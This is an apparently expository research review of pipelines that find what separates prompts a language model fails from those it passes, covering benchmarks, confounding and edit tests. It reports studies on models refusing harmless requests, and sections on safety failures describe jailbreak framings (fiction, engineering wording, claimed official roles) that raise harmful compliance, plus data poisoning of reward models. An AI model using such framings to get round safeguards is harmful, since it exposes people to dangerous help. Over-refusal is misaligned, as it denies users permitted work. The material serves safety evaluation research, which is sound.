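### SYND5 and the more visible difference

For the 2023 paper, Zhong and colleagues built SYND5, a set of 300 synthetic problems in which the most obvious difference is the wrong answer. They had GPT-4 and Claude write 54,000 texts, each with a random combination of one of 14 topics, one of 9 genres and one of 7 languages. For example, they requested a rap in French about a sports team recruiting athletes.

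Each problem has two groups of ten texts that differ in two ways. For example, group A might be all in English and group B all in French, while six texts in group A are about sports and six in group B are about art. The user wants to know how the topics differ, so the correct answer is "is sports-related" and the language is a distractor. In other problems, the share of texts with the wanted property is 80% or 100%.

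The distractor can mislead the verifier as well as the proposer. "Is in English" has a validity of 1, while "is sports-related" can't exceed 0.6, so if the proposer lists both, a verifier that ranks by validity will put the distractor first. The goal therefore has to stop the proposer from listing the distractor.

The system gives one answer per problem. With the verifier, this is the candidate with the highest validity, and without it, a random candidate. Claude v1.3 then judged whether the answer meant the same as the correct one. The results for all eight versions were:

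| | text-davinci-003, with goal | text-davinci-003, no goal | GPT-4, with goal | GPT-4, no goal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| With verifier | 12% | 2% | 27% | 15% |
| No verifier | 4% | 1% | 8% | 5% |

The goal and the verifier help most when used together. For GPT-4, the verifier adds 19 percentage points with the goal and 10 without it. This fits the test's design, since checking validity is most useful once the proposer no longer lists the distractor.

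The drop from 76% in 2022 to 27% in 2023 looks dramatic, but much of it comes from stricter scoring. SYND5 allows one answer instead of five and accepts only the same meaning. The comparison changes when both tests follow similar rules:

| One description per problem | 54 tasks, best version | SYND5, best version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same meaning only | 24% | 27% |
| Close meanings also count | 59% | 53% |

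This comparison is rough because people rated one test and a language model rated the other. Still, the 2023 system did no better even though it had a stronger proposer and was given the user's goal. That suggests the distractor made SYND5 harder, apart from any effect of the different raters.

SYND5 also requires very specific answers. The judge's instructions give "sports" and "sports team recruiting new members" as related but not equivalent topics, so a system that answers only "sports" can still score zero. A variant with *New York Times* articles used broader topics, such as politics and the arts, with location as the other property. With the goal and the verifier, GPT-4 scored 55% on this variant and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 61%, up from 27% for both on the synthetic texts. The articles also differ from the synthetic texts in other ways, but the broader topics probably account for part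 of the gain.

Replacing Claude with text-davinci-003 as the judge lowered GPT-4's best result from 27% to 23% and text-davinci-003's best result from 12% to 6%. The ranking of the versions barely changed, so SYND5 is more useful for comparing designs than for estimating how often a pipeline succeeds.

These results are also dated, since both proposers are several generations old. SYND5 is further limited for safety work because each group has only ten texts. The proposer could read most or all of them, so SYND5 hardly tests whether a pipeline can find a difference in hundreds of prompts from a few small samples.

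### Known failures on mathematics and health questions

Stringham and colleagues ran a test closer to the safety problem, comparing questions a target model answered wrongly with questions it answered correctly. They used MathCAMPS, a set of school mathematics problems labeled by skill, and the mathematics and health questions in MMLU. They counted a skill or subject as a known failure pattern if its error ratio was at least 0.5. A method then had to describe these patterns without seeing the labels.

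The simplest method, Direct, gives GPT-4o all the failing questions, but no passing ones, and asks what the failing questions have in common. The researchers compared it with a version of D5 that contrasts failing and passing questions, using GPT-4o as both proposer and verifier. They also tested two methods that start by clustering. IntegrAI describes each cluster and revises the description using similar questions from outside the cluster. Mapper Graphs merges neighboring clusters to find groups with a high error ratio and high coverage, then applies the Direct prompt to the failures in each group.

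OpenAI's o3-mini rated how well each description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). For $K$ known patterns $t_1,\dots,t_K$ and generated descriptions $g_j$, the recall score is

$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_j\, s(g_j,t_k),$$

where $s$ is the rating. Each known pattern gets the rating of its best match, and the score is the average. On the Direct method's output, o3-mini agreed closely with a human rater (weighted kappa of 0.84).

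| Questions and target model | Known patterns | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper Graphs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MathCAMPS, GPT-4o | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Sonnet | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Haiku | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
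| MMLU mathematics, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| MMLU health, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Direct beat D5 in six of the seven comparisons, and in all seven when the researchers also supplied the target model's written reasoning. Adding the reasoning had mixed effects. On Claude 3 Opus, it lowered D5's score from 3.33 to 2.42, apparently because the descriptions shifted from mathematical concepts to general remarks about complexity or the number of steps.

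A score near 4 generally means the description is detailed enough to use, while a 3 often means it leaves out something important. Most of the results are mediocre by that standard. The number of patterns doesn't explain the differences, since Direct scored only 3.00 when there was one pattern to find.

### Why reading only failures scored higher

A method does better without the passing questions, which is surprising because the task is to find what separates them from the failing ones. The comparison changes several things at once, so leaving out the passing questions may not be what caused the improvement.

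Direct and D5 probably didn't receive the same number of examples. Direct received every failing question. D5 used its default sampling settings, and Stringham and colleagues don't report how many questions it received. If it sampled as the 2023 version did, with at most 25 texts from each group per prompt, then Direct's prompts included more of the failures. Direct's advantage could then come from these additional failures, and leaving out the passing questions may have made no difference or even hurt its performance.

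The Direct prompt also includes two instructions that the D5 prompt lacks: the list should ideally cover all the failing questions, and it should avoid vague words such as "complex". A list that covers many kinds of failure suits this recall score, which rises with each known pattern matched. D5 scores each candidate's validity separately, so several of its final descriptions could cover the same pattern.

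The largest gap, 4.47 against 2.93 on MMLU mathematics, has a further explanation. All five subjects counted as known failure patterns, so a method could get a perfect score by listing the subjects in the test, without identifying which questions the model got right. The passing questions came from the same five subjects, and a method that looks for contrasts would tend to leave out whatever both groups share. This can't explain the result for GPT-3.5 Turbo on MathCAMPS, where only five of the 49 skills counted and Direct still scored higher, 3.67 to 2.40.

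The recall score also has no penalty for descriptions that fit passing questions equally well. In the invented safety test, "uses full sentences" fits nearly every prompt in both groups, but a proposer given only failures might well list it because it has no passing prompts to compare them with. If the list also includes "presents the request as fiction", and fiction is the known pattern, the list gets a perfect recall score. D5 limited padding by returning only as many descriptions as there were known patterns, but the score still doesn't measure how often each description fits passing questions.

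A broad description can also get partial credit for several known patterns. All four known patterns for Claude 3 Opus involved fractions, and the description "requires addition of fractions" received ratings of 3, 2, 3 and 3 against them. That description alone would give a recall of 2.75 on a scale that starts at 1.

These results therefore don't show that passing prompts are unnecessary. A fair test would keep the failing examples and the instructions the same, add or remove only the passing examples, and measure the validity of the resulting descriptions on held-out questions. Until someone runs that test, a developer can use one proposer that reads only failures and another that reads both groups, as long as the verifier checks every candidate description against both groups.

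Even imperfect descriptions can help people predict a model's mistakes. Stringham and colleagues showed 20 people descriptions of where GPT-3.5 Turbo does well and badly on MMLU, which an earlier study had generated with IntegrAI. Afterwards, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting its mistakes. But on questions about moral scenarios, the accuracy of participants' predictions fell from 64% to 12%. They may have applied a description of the model as good at sociology, which didn't really cover those questions. If so, a vague description can make people less accurate on questions that only resemble the ones it covers.

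### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks test whether language models can find hypotheses in data for more kinds of problems than the earlier tests covered. None of them compares failing safety prompts with passing ones.

In DiscoveryBench, a system receives one or more data tables and a goal, then proposes a hypothesis about how the variables are related. A language model breaks this hypothesis and the reference into smaller claims, then scores whether the context, the variables and the relationship match. *Agentics 2.0* (2026) cites 33.7 out of 100 as the best score in a set of results from 2025. The score includes partial credit, so it isn't the percentage of hypotheses the best system found, and models released since then may do better. Still, recovering a known relationship was difficult for systems much newer than GPT-4, although analyzing tables requires programming and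 statistics that comparing prompts does not.

*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines seven real tasks with five synthetic ones, for a total of 194 datasets. It measures how many of the known hypotheses a method discovers, and whether the method's hypotheses are useful and carry over to other data. Using both kinds of task is sensible because only the synthetic ones have an answer known for certain. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) makes the related criticism that benchmarks built from observed data generally lack a fully specified underlying mechanism. Without one, a system may lose points for a correct answer, as the 2022 system did on the film reviews.

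The main weakness of a recall score is that a model can do well on it by guessing widely. *HypoSpace* (2025) addresses this with small problems in causal inference, 3D structure and genetics, for which a program can list every hypothesis that fits the observations. It reports the share of that list that the model found, along with the share of the model's hypotheses that fit and the share that aren't repeats. A model that guesses widely will have a low share that fit. The models tested include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Nobody can list every true description of 2,000 prompts, but a safety test could still report false descriptions and repeats alongside recall.

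Some newer systems also learn from past attempts. *HypoForge* (Qian, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that compares its hypotheses with reference hypotheses and saves the lessons as written instructions for later tasks. The paper reports that it consistently outperforms existing systems. A recovery test of such a system is informative only if the known answers are new to it.

### Planting failures in safety prompts

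A recovery test for safety prompts would need failures that follow a known rule. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) builds a similar test for data tables. Its benchmark, OpenHypBench, keeps the variables of real datasets and their ranges of values, but replaces the relationships between the variables with invented ones. It contains 351 of these planted mechanisms, so the researchers know what a method should find.

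The simplest test on safety prompts would leave out the target model. Researchers could take 2,000 real safety prompts, of which 280 present the request as fiction, and assign the pass and fail labels themselves. They would label each fiction prompt as failing with a probability of 43%, and every other prompt with a probability of 16%. The fiction description would then have a validity of about 0.20. That is far smaller than the differences in SYND5, where at least 60% of the texts in a group have the wanted property, and closer to the human estimates for D5's discoveries, which averaged 0.12.

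A single planted rule wouldn't be enough, because real failures can follow more complicated ones. In OpenHypBench, some mechanisms apply only to part of the data, and others appear reversed when the data is pooled. The second kind could easily occur in a safety test:

| | Fiction prompts that fail | Other prompts that fail |
|---|---:|---:|
| Requests about drugs | 12 of 20 (60%) | 240 of 480 (50%) |
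| All other requests | 34 of 340 (10%) | 58 of 1,160 (5%) |
| Total | 46 of 360 (13%) | 298 of 1,640 (18%) |

Fiction raises the failure rate for both kinds of request, but fiction prompts fail less often overall because few of them are about drugs. A pipeline that compares the unmatched groups would describe passing prompts as fiction. One that matches prompts by subject should correctly associate fiction with failing.

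The test would also need rules that a proposer is unlikely to guess. A proposer can suggest well-known tricks without reading any prompts, so recovering a planted rule that makes fiction prompts fail more often would be weak evidence that it used the prompts. Recovering "mentions a day of the week", or a rule that makes fiction prompts fail less often, would be stronger evidence. Researchers should also run the pipeline on randomly assigned labels, where every accepted description is a false finding.

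Planted rules also make scoring easier. *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), a survey, covers benchmarks that compare a hypothesis with the reference using measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words or phrases. On these measures, "asks for a story or script" would score low against "presents the request as fiction". A language-model judge handles different wording better, but SYND5's scores changed with the judge. With a planted rule, researchers can instead compare the prompts that the rule and the description each cover. Suppose the rule applies to 280 prompts, the story description fits 240, and 210 prompts are in both groups. The description captures 75% of the prompts under the rule, and 87.5% of the prompts it fits are correct. Human labels would be better for this check than the pipeline's own verifier, since the verifier's mistakes could affect both the choice of the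 description and its score.

Assigned labels test the proposer, the verifier and the acceptance rules, but not the target model or the judge. To test those too, researchers would have to train a model to fail under a known condition and then run the full pipeline on its responses. The training might not produce exactly the intended rule. A model trained to comply with fictional requests might also comply with other kinds of role-play. It might also fail less often than planned, much as the fine-tuned Gemma model in the comparison by Kempf and colleagues rarely assumed that its user was a woman. The researchers would therefore need to measure the trained model's behavior on paired prompts with and without the planted feature before treating a missed description as the pipeline's error.

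## What the pipelines have found about real failures, and when a difference is a cause

Most published findings about real models come from ordinary accuracy tests or from people's preferences between chatbots, and few concern safety. The safety studies described below compare responses or votes, or measure the effect of factors the researchers chose themselves. None gives a proposer the safety prompts that one target model failed and passed, and then checks the proposer's descriptions on held-out prompts.

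### The errors of two inference models

D5's clearest finding about model errors concerns natural language inference rather than safety. In this task, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned one model on the MNLI dataset and another on a similar dataset, SNLI. They then compared the MNLI examples that only the MNLI model got right with those that only the SNLI model got right. D5 reported that the second group more often "has an informal tone, such as slang or colloquial speech". The human-rated validity on held-out examples was 0.08, which is small but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002).

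The direction of the difference doesn't fit the explanation Zhong and colleagues suggest. They suggest that MNLI covers more genres, including informal ones, so the model trained on it handles informal text better. If so, informal examples should be more common in group A, where the MNLI model was right. Either the explanation is wrong or the paper has swapped the two groups. A developer who trusted the explanation could end up fixing the wrong model.

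The design would suit safety prompts well. A developer with two chatbots could compare the prompts on which only the first fails with those on which only the second fails. This would exclude requests that both chatbots refuse or both answer harmfully, which would remove much of the effect of the prompts' subject. However, the comparison would miss any weakness the chatbots share.

### Preferences, code and arithmetic

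ASICS, the system that proposes, filters and scores categories of questions, also produced findings only on general data. In their comparison of Llama 3 70B with Claude 3 Opus, Sobhani and colleagues got these results on held-out questions for the five categories they tested:

| Category of request | Llama preferred |
|---|---:|
| Psychological insight | 60.4% |
| *All requests* | *52.5%* |
| Logical reasoning and deduction | 46.9% |
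| Jokes and humor | 45.0% |
| Knowledge of fictional universes | 40.6% |
| Making a text more professional | 35.4% |

Only the last category was still significant after the Bonferroni correction, but the paper's abstract also reports that Llama is weaker at making text humorous and better at psychological insight. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

A second application used BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems. GPT-4o solved 60.5% of the problems overall, but only 37.3% of those on network operations and 39.6% of those on collecting data from websites. Both drops remained significant after the correction. Sobhani and colleagues stress that CodeLlama 70B, which did 11 points worse overall, beat GPT-4o in both categories, with 39.0% and 41.7%. These percentages are consistent with 23 correct answers against 22 on 59 network problems, and 20 against 19 on 48 data collection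 problems, so CodeLlama's lead seems to be one problem in each category. The evidence that GPT-4o is weak at network code is much better than the evidence that CodeLlama is stronger.

ASICS found four categories among the grade-school mathematics questions that Claude 1.2 got wrong, such as calculating ages and elapsed times. As a check, Claude 3 Opus wrote 370 new questions in these categories, and four Claude models answered them. Every model did worse in every category than on the original test, by 10 to 38 percentage points.

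A safety team could do the same with a description of failing prompts by writing new prompts that fit it and counting the harmful answers. It would also need new prompts that don't fit, to check whether any increase in harmful answers came from the way the new prompts were written. Sobhani and colleagues compared their new questions only with the original test, so some of the drop they found could have come from Claude 3 Opus writing harder questions or making mistakes in the answers.

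### When people prefer the unsafe answer

The most detailed safety finding comes from preference data. Developers train chatbots partly on human choices between two responses to the same prompt, so if people often choose the harmful response, the chatbot may learn to give it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for properties that predict these choices in seven datasets.

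Their method resembles HypotheSAEs, which has the same first author. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the embeddings of the two responses. Each autoencoder has only 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. GPT-5 describes each feature after reading five pairs on which the feature is strong. GPT-5 mini then reads 300 held-out pairs and decides which response in each pair fits the description better. The method keeps a description only if the correlation between these answers and the feature is significant after a Bonferroni correction.

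A regression then estimates how each feature relates to the choice:

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell).$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ for the pair, $\ell$ is the difference in length between the responses, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. Including length matters because people often prefer longer responses, and a feature that is merely common in long responses would otherwise look popular. The paper reports each result as a change in win rate, the predicted chance that people prefer a response, with length held constant:

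| Dataset | Description of the response | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate role-play and descriptions | −14 points | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% |

Anthropic collected the HH-RLHF dataset to train helpful and harmless assistants. Its annotators preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests, but users of Chatbot Arena voted against refusals more strongly than against any other property. A developer who trains on both datasets gives the model contradictory examples.

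People may vote against a refusal because it was unnecessary rather than because they prefer harmful content, so Movva and colleagues read the pairs on which the refusal feature was strongest. They found that the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests and that the other response often contained unsafe content. They also checked whether the preference for sexual content was only a dislike of refusals. They removed every pair with an explicit refusal, 8.8% of the dataset, and the effect did not change. The refusal feature occurs in 16% of pairs, which suggests that its description, "refuses the user's request", is loose.

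Zeng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the prompts. Their system, EvalTree, sorted Chatbot Arena's prompts into a tree of categories and ranked 64 models in each one. When they looked for categories in which strong models such as GPT-4 ranked unexpectedly low, they found one with many toxic requests, where voters tended to prefer models that gave toxic responses over models that refused. The description is more credible because two different methods support it, but both used votes from the same site, so other people might vote differently.

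Movva and colleagues also reversed the human choice in up to 1,000 of the pairs with the strongest refusal feature, then trained a reward model, which learns to score responses as people would, on the changed data. Its accuracy on the safety part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%; guessing would give 25%. Its other scores stayed within the original margin of error. This is good evidence that the votes in those pairs make a reward model less safe. It doesn't establish why people voted as they did, and Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature whether or not the feature caused the votes.

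### Features of safe and unsafe responses

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, applied sparse autoencoders to about 102,000 pairs of responses from two safety datasets. They trained reward models on the pairs and then an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the reward models' activations. If $h_i^+$ is the total activation of feature $i$ over the preferred responses and $h_i^-$ the total over the rejected ones, the feature's score is

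$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}.$$

The constant $C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all features. It keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores.

GPT-4o rated how relevant each high-scoring feature was to safety, from 1 to 5, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 features with a rating of 5. The 100 features with the largest scores, positive or negative, had much higher ratings than 100 random ones. On a separate sample of 500 features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time. These ratings measure only whether a feature is about safety, so a description could get a 5 and still fit preferred and rejected responses equally often. The verifier is needed to check for this.

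The top feature shows why that check would be useful. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but its score was positive (0.59). By the formula, a positive score means the feature is more active in the preferred responses, which should be the safer ones. The score may be an absolute value, or the description may be inaccurate.

Shi and colleagues then used the 32 features to find pairs that contributed little to safety or worked against it. Removing these pairs before training improved the reward models' safety scores, which were already above 92% on the original RewardBench. An attacker can use the same comparison to make a model less safe.

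### Why models refuse harmless requests

Two studies of over-refusal come close to the method but don't use all of it. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) starts with the harmful prompts used in safety training. GPT-4o removes the explicitly harmful words from each prompt and leaves the rest unchanged. In an invented example, "write a tutorial on how to build a bomb" might become "write a tutorial on how to build". The paper calls the remaining text a refusal trigger, and proposes that a model learns to refuse it along with the harmful words.

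To test this, the paper compares the model's internal activations on harmless requests. Requests the model refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered. This fits the proposal, but the test only compares two groups, so something else about the refused requests could explain the difference. The method also has no proposer that reads refused and accepted requests, so it can find only triggers that occur in the training prompts.

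*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gives models different personas and several wordings of the same task, then uses a regression and a sensitivity analysis to estimate how much each factor contributes to false refusals. When the task was to judge offensiveness and the wording didn't force an answer, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time and Gemma 2 9B 40%. On an inference task, refusals hardly varied with the wording. Because the researchers set the persona and the wording themselves, these results are better evidence about causes than a comparison of existing prompts would be, but they cover only factors the researchers thought of in advance.

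### When fiction travels with a topic

A description can be true of failing prompts, hold up on held-out prompts, and still name a property that has no effect on the target model. This problem, called confounding, happens when that property tends to occur with another that does have an effect.

In the first version of the invented safety test, the fiction description had a validity of 0.15. Suppose that 500 of the 2,000 prompts are about drugs, and that whoever wrote them was fond of stories:

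| | Fiction prompts that fail | Other prompts that fail |
|---|---:|---:|
| Requests about drugs | 105 of 210 (50%) | 145 of 290 (50%) |
| All other requests | 15 of 150 (10%) | 135 of 1,350 (10%) |
| Total | 120 of 360 (33%) | 280 of 1,640 (17%) |

Fiction prompts fail twice as often overall only because more than half of them are about drugs. Among drug requests, and among other requests, fiction makes no difference to the failure rate. The description that fiction prompts fail more often would also fit held-out prompts from the same test, since the same person wrote them. If the developer trained the chatbot to be more careful with stories, the drug failures would mostly remain, and novelists might get more refusals.

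Matching the groups by subject exposes this case because the subject is easy to record. Other confounders are harder to see. Fiction prompts may be longer, come from one dataset, or contain more polite phrases. Matching on everything at once soon leaves too few prompts to compare.

Real findings can also be accurate descriptions whose obvious interpretation is doubtful. In one of D5's results, women's descriptions of happy moments mention children or family more often than men's do. Zhong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean family plays a larger part in women's relationships, because women may mention people more often in general. Movva and colleagues found that responses about environmental sustainability lost 34 points of win rate in the Community Alignment dataset. The examples suggested that annotators were rejecting responses that brought up sustainability when it was irrelevant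 to the prompt. Hostility to environmentalism seemed an unlikely reason, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left.

### A gap with several explanations

*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026), a study of harmful requests, shows how hard it can be to find the cause of a large difference in safety behavior. Bugaud tested five open-weight models in seven areas of harm, with 20 scenarios per area. Each scenario has an analytical prompt, which asks the model to identify the harm, and an operational prompt, which asks for help committing it. Each model answered every prompt three times, for 4,200 responses in total. Bugaud wrote the prompts and chose the categories, so no proposer was involved.

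The models gave substantive help with 14.7% of the operational requests about human trafficking and 85.7% of those about surveillance. The widest gap within one area was in labor, where the models never helped with migrant exploitation but helped with worker surveillance 84.4% of the time. The 84.4% figure is consistent with 38 of 45 responses, which would mean only three scenarios. A language model judged the responses, and a second one agreed with it closely on 140 responses (kappa of 0.90). No person checked the labels, which Bugaud considers the study's main limitation.

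He lists five possible explanations:

- The models react to particular words, such as "bribe" or "traffick".
- They refuse more reliably when a harm, and refusals of it, were common in their training data.
- They refuse more reliably when a specific criminal law covers the harm.
- Engineering language, such as "design" or "architecture", makes them treat the request as a technical task.
- A claim to hold some official position makes them more willing to help.

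An earlier passage in the paper gives a slightly different list, which includes the possibility that the judge is more sensitive to some harms than others. The paper proposes a test for each of the five possibilities in the main list but reports no results.

Bugaud favors the last two explanations for the labor gap. He argues that neither vocabulary nor law can fully explain it, because the analytical and operational prompts share the same harm terms and legal background. But the 84.4-point gap is between prompts on two subjects, migrant exploitation and worker surveillance, not between analytical and operational prompts. Prompts on these two subjects naturally use different words, and Bugaud describes the first subject as linked to federal trafficking law and the second as unregulated. The gap is therefore compatible with all five explanations.

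The explanations are hard to separate because subject, vocabulary and framing changed together across the prompts. Bugaud sorted the 140 operational prompts by framing and found engineering language in 47% and a claimed role in 81%. Prompts about surveillance and scientific fraud tended to combine the two, while prompts in the areas with the most refusals mostly had a claimed role alone and named the harm in plain criminal terms. A pipeline that compared the failing and passing prompts from this study might well return "describes the task as designing a system", and that description would have high validity whichever explanation was correct.

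Bugaud also ran the same scenarios on five closed models through GitHub's Copilot tool, which adds its own instructions and filters. Average rates of harmful help were much lower, ranging from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6% for GPT-4.1. Scientific fraud and surveillance were again the two worst areas on average, so the pattern is less likely to be a quirk of small open models. But the prompts paired the same subjects with the same framings, so these results can't separate the effects of subject and framing either.

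### The edit test

To find out whether a property causes failures, the developer has to change that property and leave everything else alone. The test has four steps:

1. Choose requests that don't fit the description, without looking at whether they failed.
2. Write a second version of each that does fit, keeping the harmful request itself the same.
3. Run both versions through the target model with the same settings, and have the same judge label the responses.
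4. Compare the two results for each request.

Suppose the developer does this with 200 plain requests and a story version of each. The results might be:

| | Story version fails | Story version passes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain version fails | 30 | 10 |
| Plain version passes | 34 | 126 |

The plain versions fail 40 times (20%) and the story versions 64 times (32%), so the estimated effect of the edit is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 18. The 156 requests with the same result in both versions add nothing to the difference. McNemar's test, a standard method for such pairs, therefore uses only the other 44, of which 34 fail only in the story version and 10 only in the plain version. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 4 times in 10,000. In the confounded example above, the two directions would have been about equally common,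 because the subject stays the same within each pair.

Some of these 44 changes would have happened without any edit, because a target model can answer the same prompt differently on another run. Random changes should go in both directions about equally if the developer chose the requests without regard to the result.

Random changes in outcome between runs don't balance out if the developer starts with failures. Suppose the developer removes the story from each of the 120 failing fiction prompts. If every prompt draws a harmful answer 60% of the time, about 48 will pass on a second run even without the edit, but the edit will seem to have fixed them. The developer should therefore compare the edited prompts with a new run of the originals, not with the old labels. Removing the property is still worth doing, because it tests the property on prompts that someone originally wrote as fiction.

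### When an edit changes too much

Turning a request into a story also makes it longer, adds characters and moves the harmful part further from the beginning. Any of these could account for the 12 points. The developer can add a third version, with a paragraph of non-fiction background of the same length as the story:

| Version of the 200 requests | Average length | Harmful answers |
|---|---:|---:|
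| Plain | 20 words | 40 (20%) |
| With non-fiction background | 90 words | 60 (30%) |
| As a story | 90 words | 64 (32%) |

With these numbers, most of the apparent effect of fiction comes from putting any long passage around the request. The remaining 2 points are too few to distinguish from zero with 200 requests. "Gives background before the request" would describe the cause better, although the developer would need to test more versions to separate the effect of the background from that of the length.

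The edit can also change the request. A model that rewrites "explain how to do X" as a scene may produce a character who only talks about having done X. The target model can then write the scene without giving any instructions, which makes the story framing seem safer than it is. Someone should check each pair before the target model sees it and discard any in which the request has changed.

A careful edit still doesn't protect against errors by the judge. If the judge misses 24% of unsafe stories, as one did in an earlier test, the true number of harmful answers would be about 84 instead of the 64 it found, and the true effect would be 22 points instead of 12. People should label a sample of the responses to both versions.

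### Letting a model write the edits

Writing 200 stories by hand is slow, but a language model can write them if something checks its work. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) illustrates the check with a toy task, predicting from a short text whether a papaya is tasty. A language model first proposes concepts that might separate tasty papayas from the others, such as softness and color. It then rewrites a text to change only the softness, producing "Today I ate a bright orange, firm papaya." Finally, it reads the new text and accepts it only if the softness has changed and the color hasn't. The check covers only the concepts on the list, so an edit that triples the length will pass if length isn't listed.

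Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the whole sequence for hiring, loan and university admission decisions, not safety. A proposer reads 30 applications and suggests concepts that could influence a decision. It doesn't see the target model's decisions, so it can't be misled by chance patterns in a few labels, but it also can't learn from real failures. For each concept, a language model writes one version of an application with the concept and one without. Another model discards concepts whose edits also change something else. The system then tests the remaining concepts on between 766 and 2,500 applications, using McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction. It stops early when a result is already clear or unlikely to become significant, which saves about a third of the cost.

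The effects it found in seven models are small. Adding a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approvals by 3.7 percentage points. In hiring, most significant effects were between 3 and 5 points. The 200-request test above would usually miss effects of that size. Only 67% of the detected effects have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. That is surprising for results that passed a stricter test, so the smallest effects deserve some caution.

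The system also removes any concept that appears as a stated reason in the target model's responses, because Arcuschin and colleagues wanted to find hidden influences. A developer who wants to know why a chatbot fails should leave that filter out. If fictional framing makes the chatbot comply, it explains the failure even when it appears in the chatbot's stated reasoning.

They also tested gender with several kinds of edit, changing pronouns, changing first names and adding words such as "male" to a job title. For Claude Sonnet 4, the significant effects all favored women, but their size ranged from 2.8 to 5.1 points. A developer could likewise write the fiction version as a film script, a novel or a game, and check whether the effect depends on the format.

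*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) points out that concepts are often correlated, so such edits can produce an inconsistent text if they change one concept and leave the others alone. Arcuschin and colleagues had this problem when their system gave an applicant named Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation. Changing the related details as well would bring the confounding back. Some properties can't be separated at all, since a text can hardly be a story without characters, setting or events.

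The same paper notes that changing one feature at a time misses combinations. A fictional story might have an effect only when the user also claims a professional reason for asking. To test this, the developer would need four versions of each request: plain, with the story, with the reason, and with both.

An edit test can also filter explanations before the user sees them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of why a reward model preferred one response to another, then uses edit tests to decide which to keep. From 50 pairs, it identified six likely biases, including preferences for padding and prestigious-sounding language. Training three reward models on data that targeted these biases improved their scores on two bias benchmarks. This work did not concern safety, but a safety pipeline could run the same kind of filter after the significance test, when only a few descriptions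 are left.

Three of Bugaud's five explanations could be tested with fairly simple edits to the prompt. Replacing "bribe" with a less obvious term would test the first, and he proposes deleting "I am a city official" to test the last. Rewriting "design a monitoring architecture" in ordinary words would test the effect of engineering language. The other two explanations concern the law and the training data, which rewording a prompt can't change.

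### Causes that differ from prompt to prompt

The 12-point effect is an average. In 34 of the 200 pairs only the story version failed, and in 10 only the plain version did. Some of the 10 are probably chance, but a story could make the target model more cautious about certain subjects. Breaking the pairs down by type of harm would help test this, given enough pairs of each type.

Kumar and Ahuja argue that each jailbreak prompt should be explained separately. Different jailbreaks may work by strengthening or weakening different concepts inside the model, and a strategy that works for requests about violence may fail for requests about cyberattacks. Their method changes the model's internal features one by one, moving the activations for a successful jailbreak toward those for the same request without the jailbreak, until the model refuses. On a Llama chat model, this took about six changes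 on average, while earlier methods usually failed even after 20.

The method intervenes in the model's computation, so its results are causal in a way that a difference between two groups of prompts isn't. But the method changes activations, not prompts, and a feature that restores refusal may not correspond to anything a user could add to or remove from a prompt. A developer who finds such a feature in many fiction prompts would still have to rewrite the prompts to learn which part of the story activates it.
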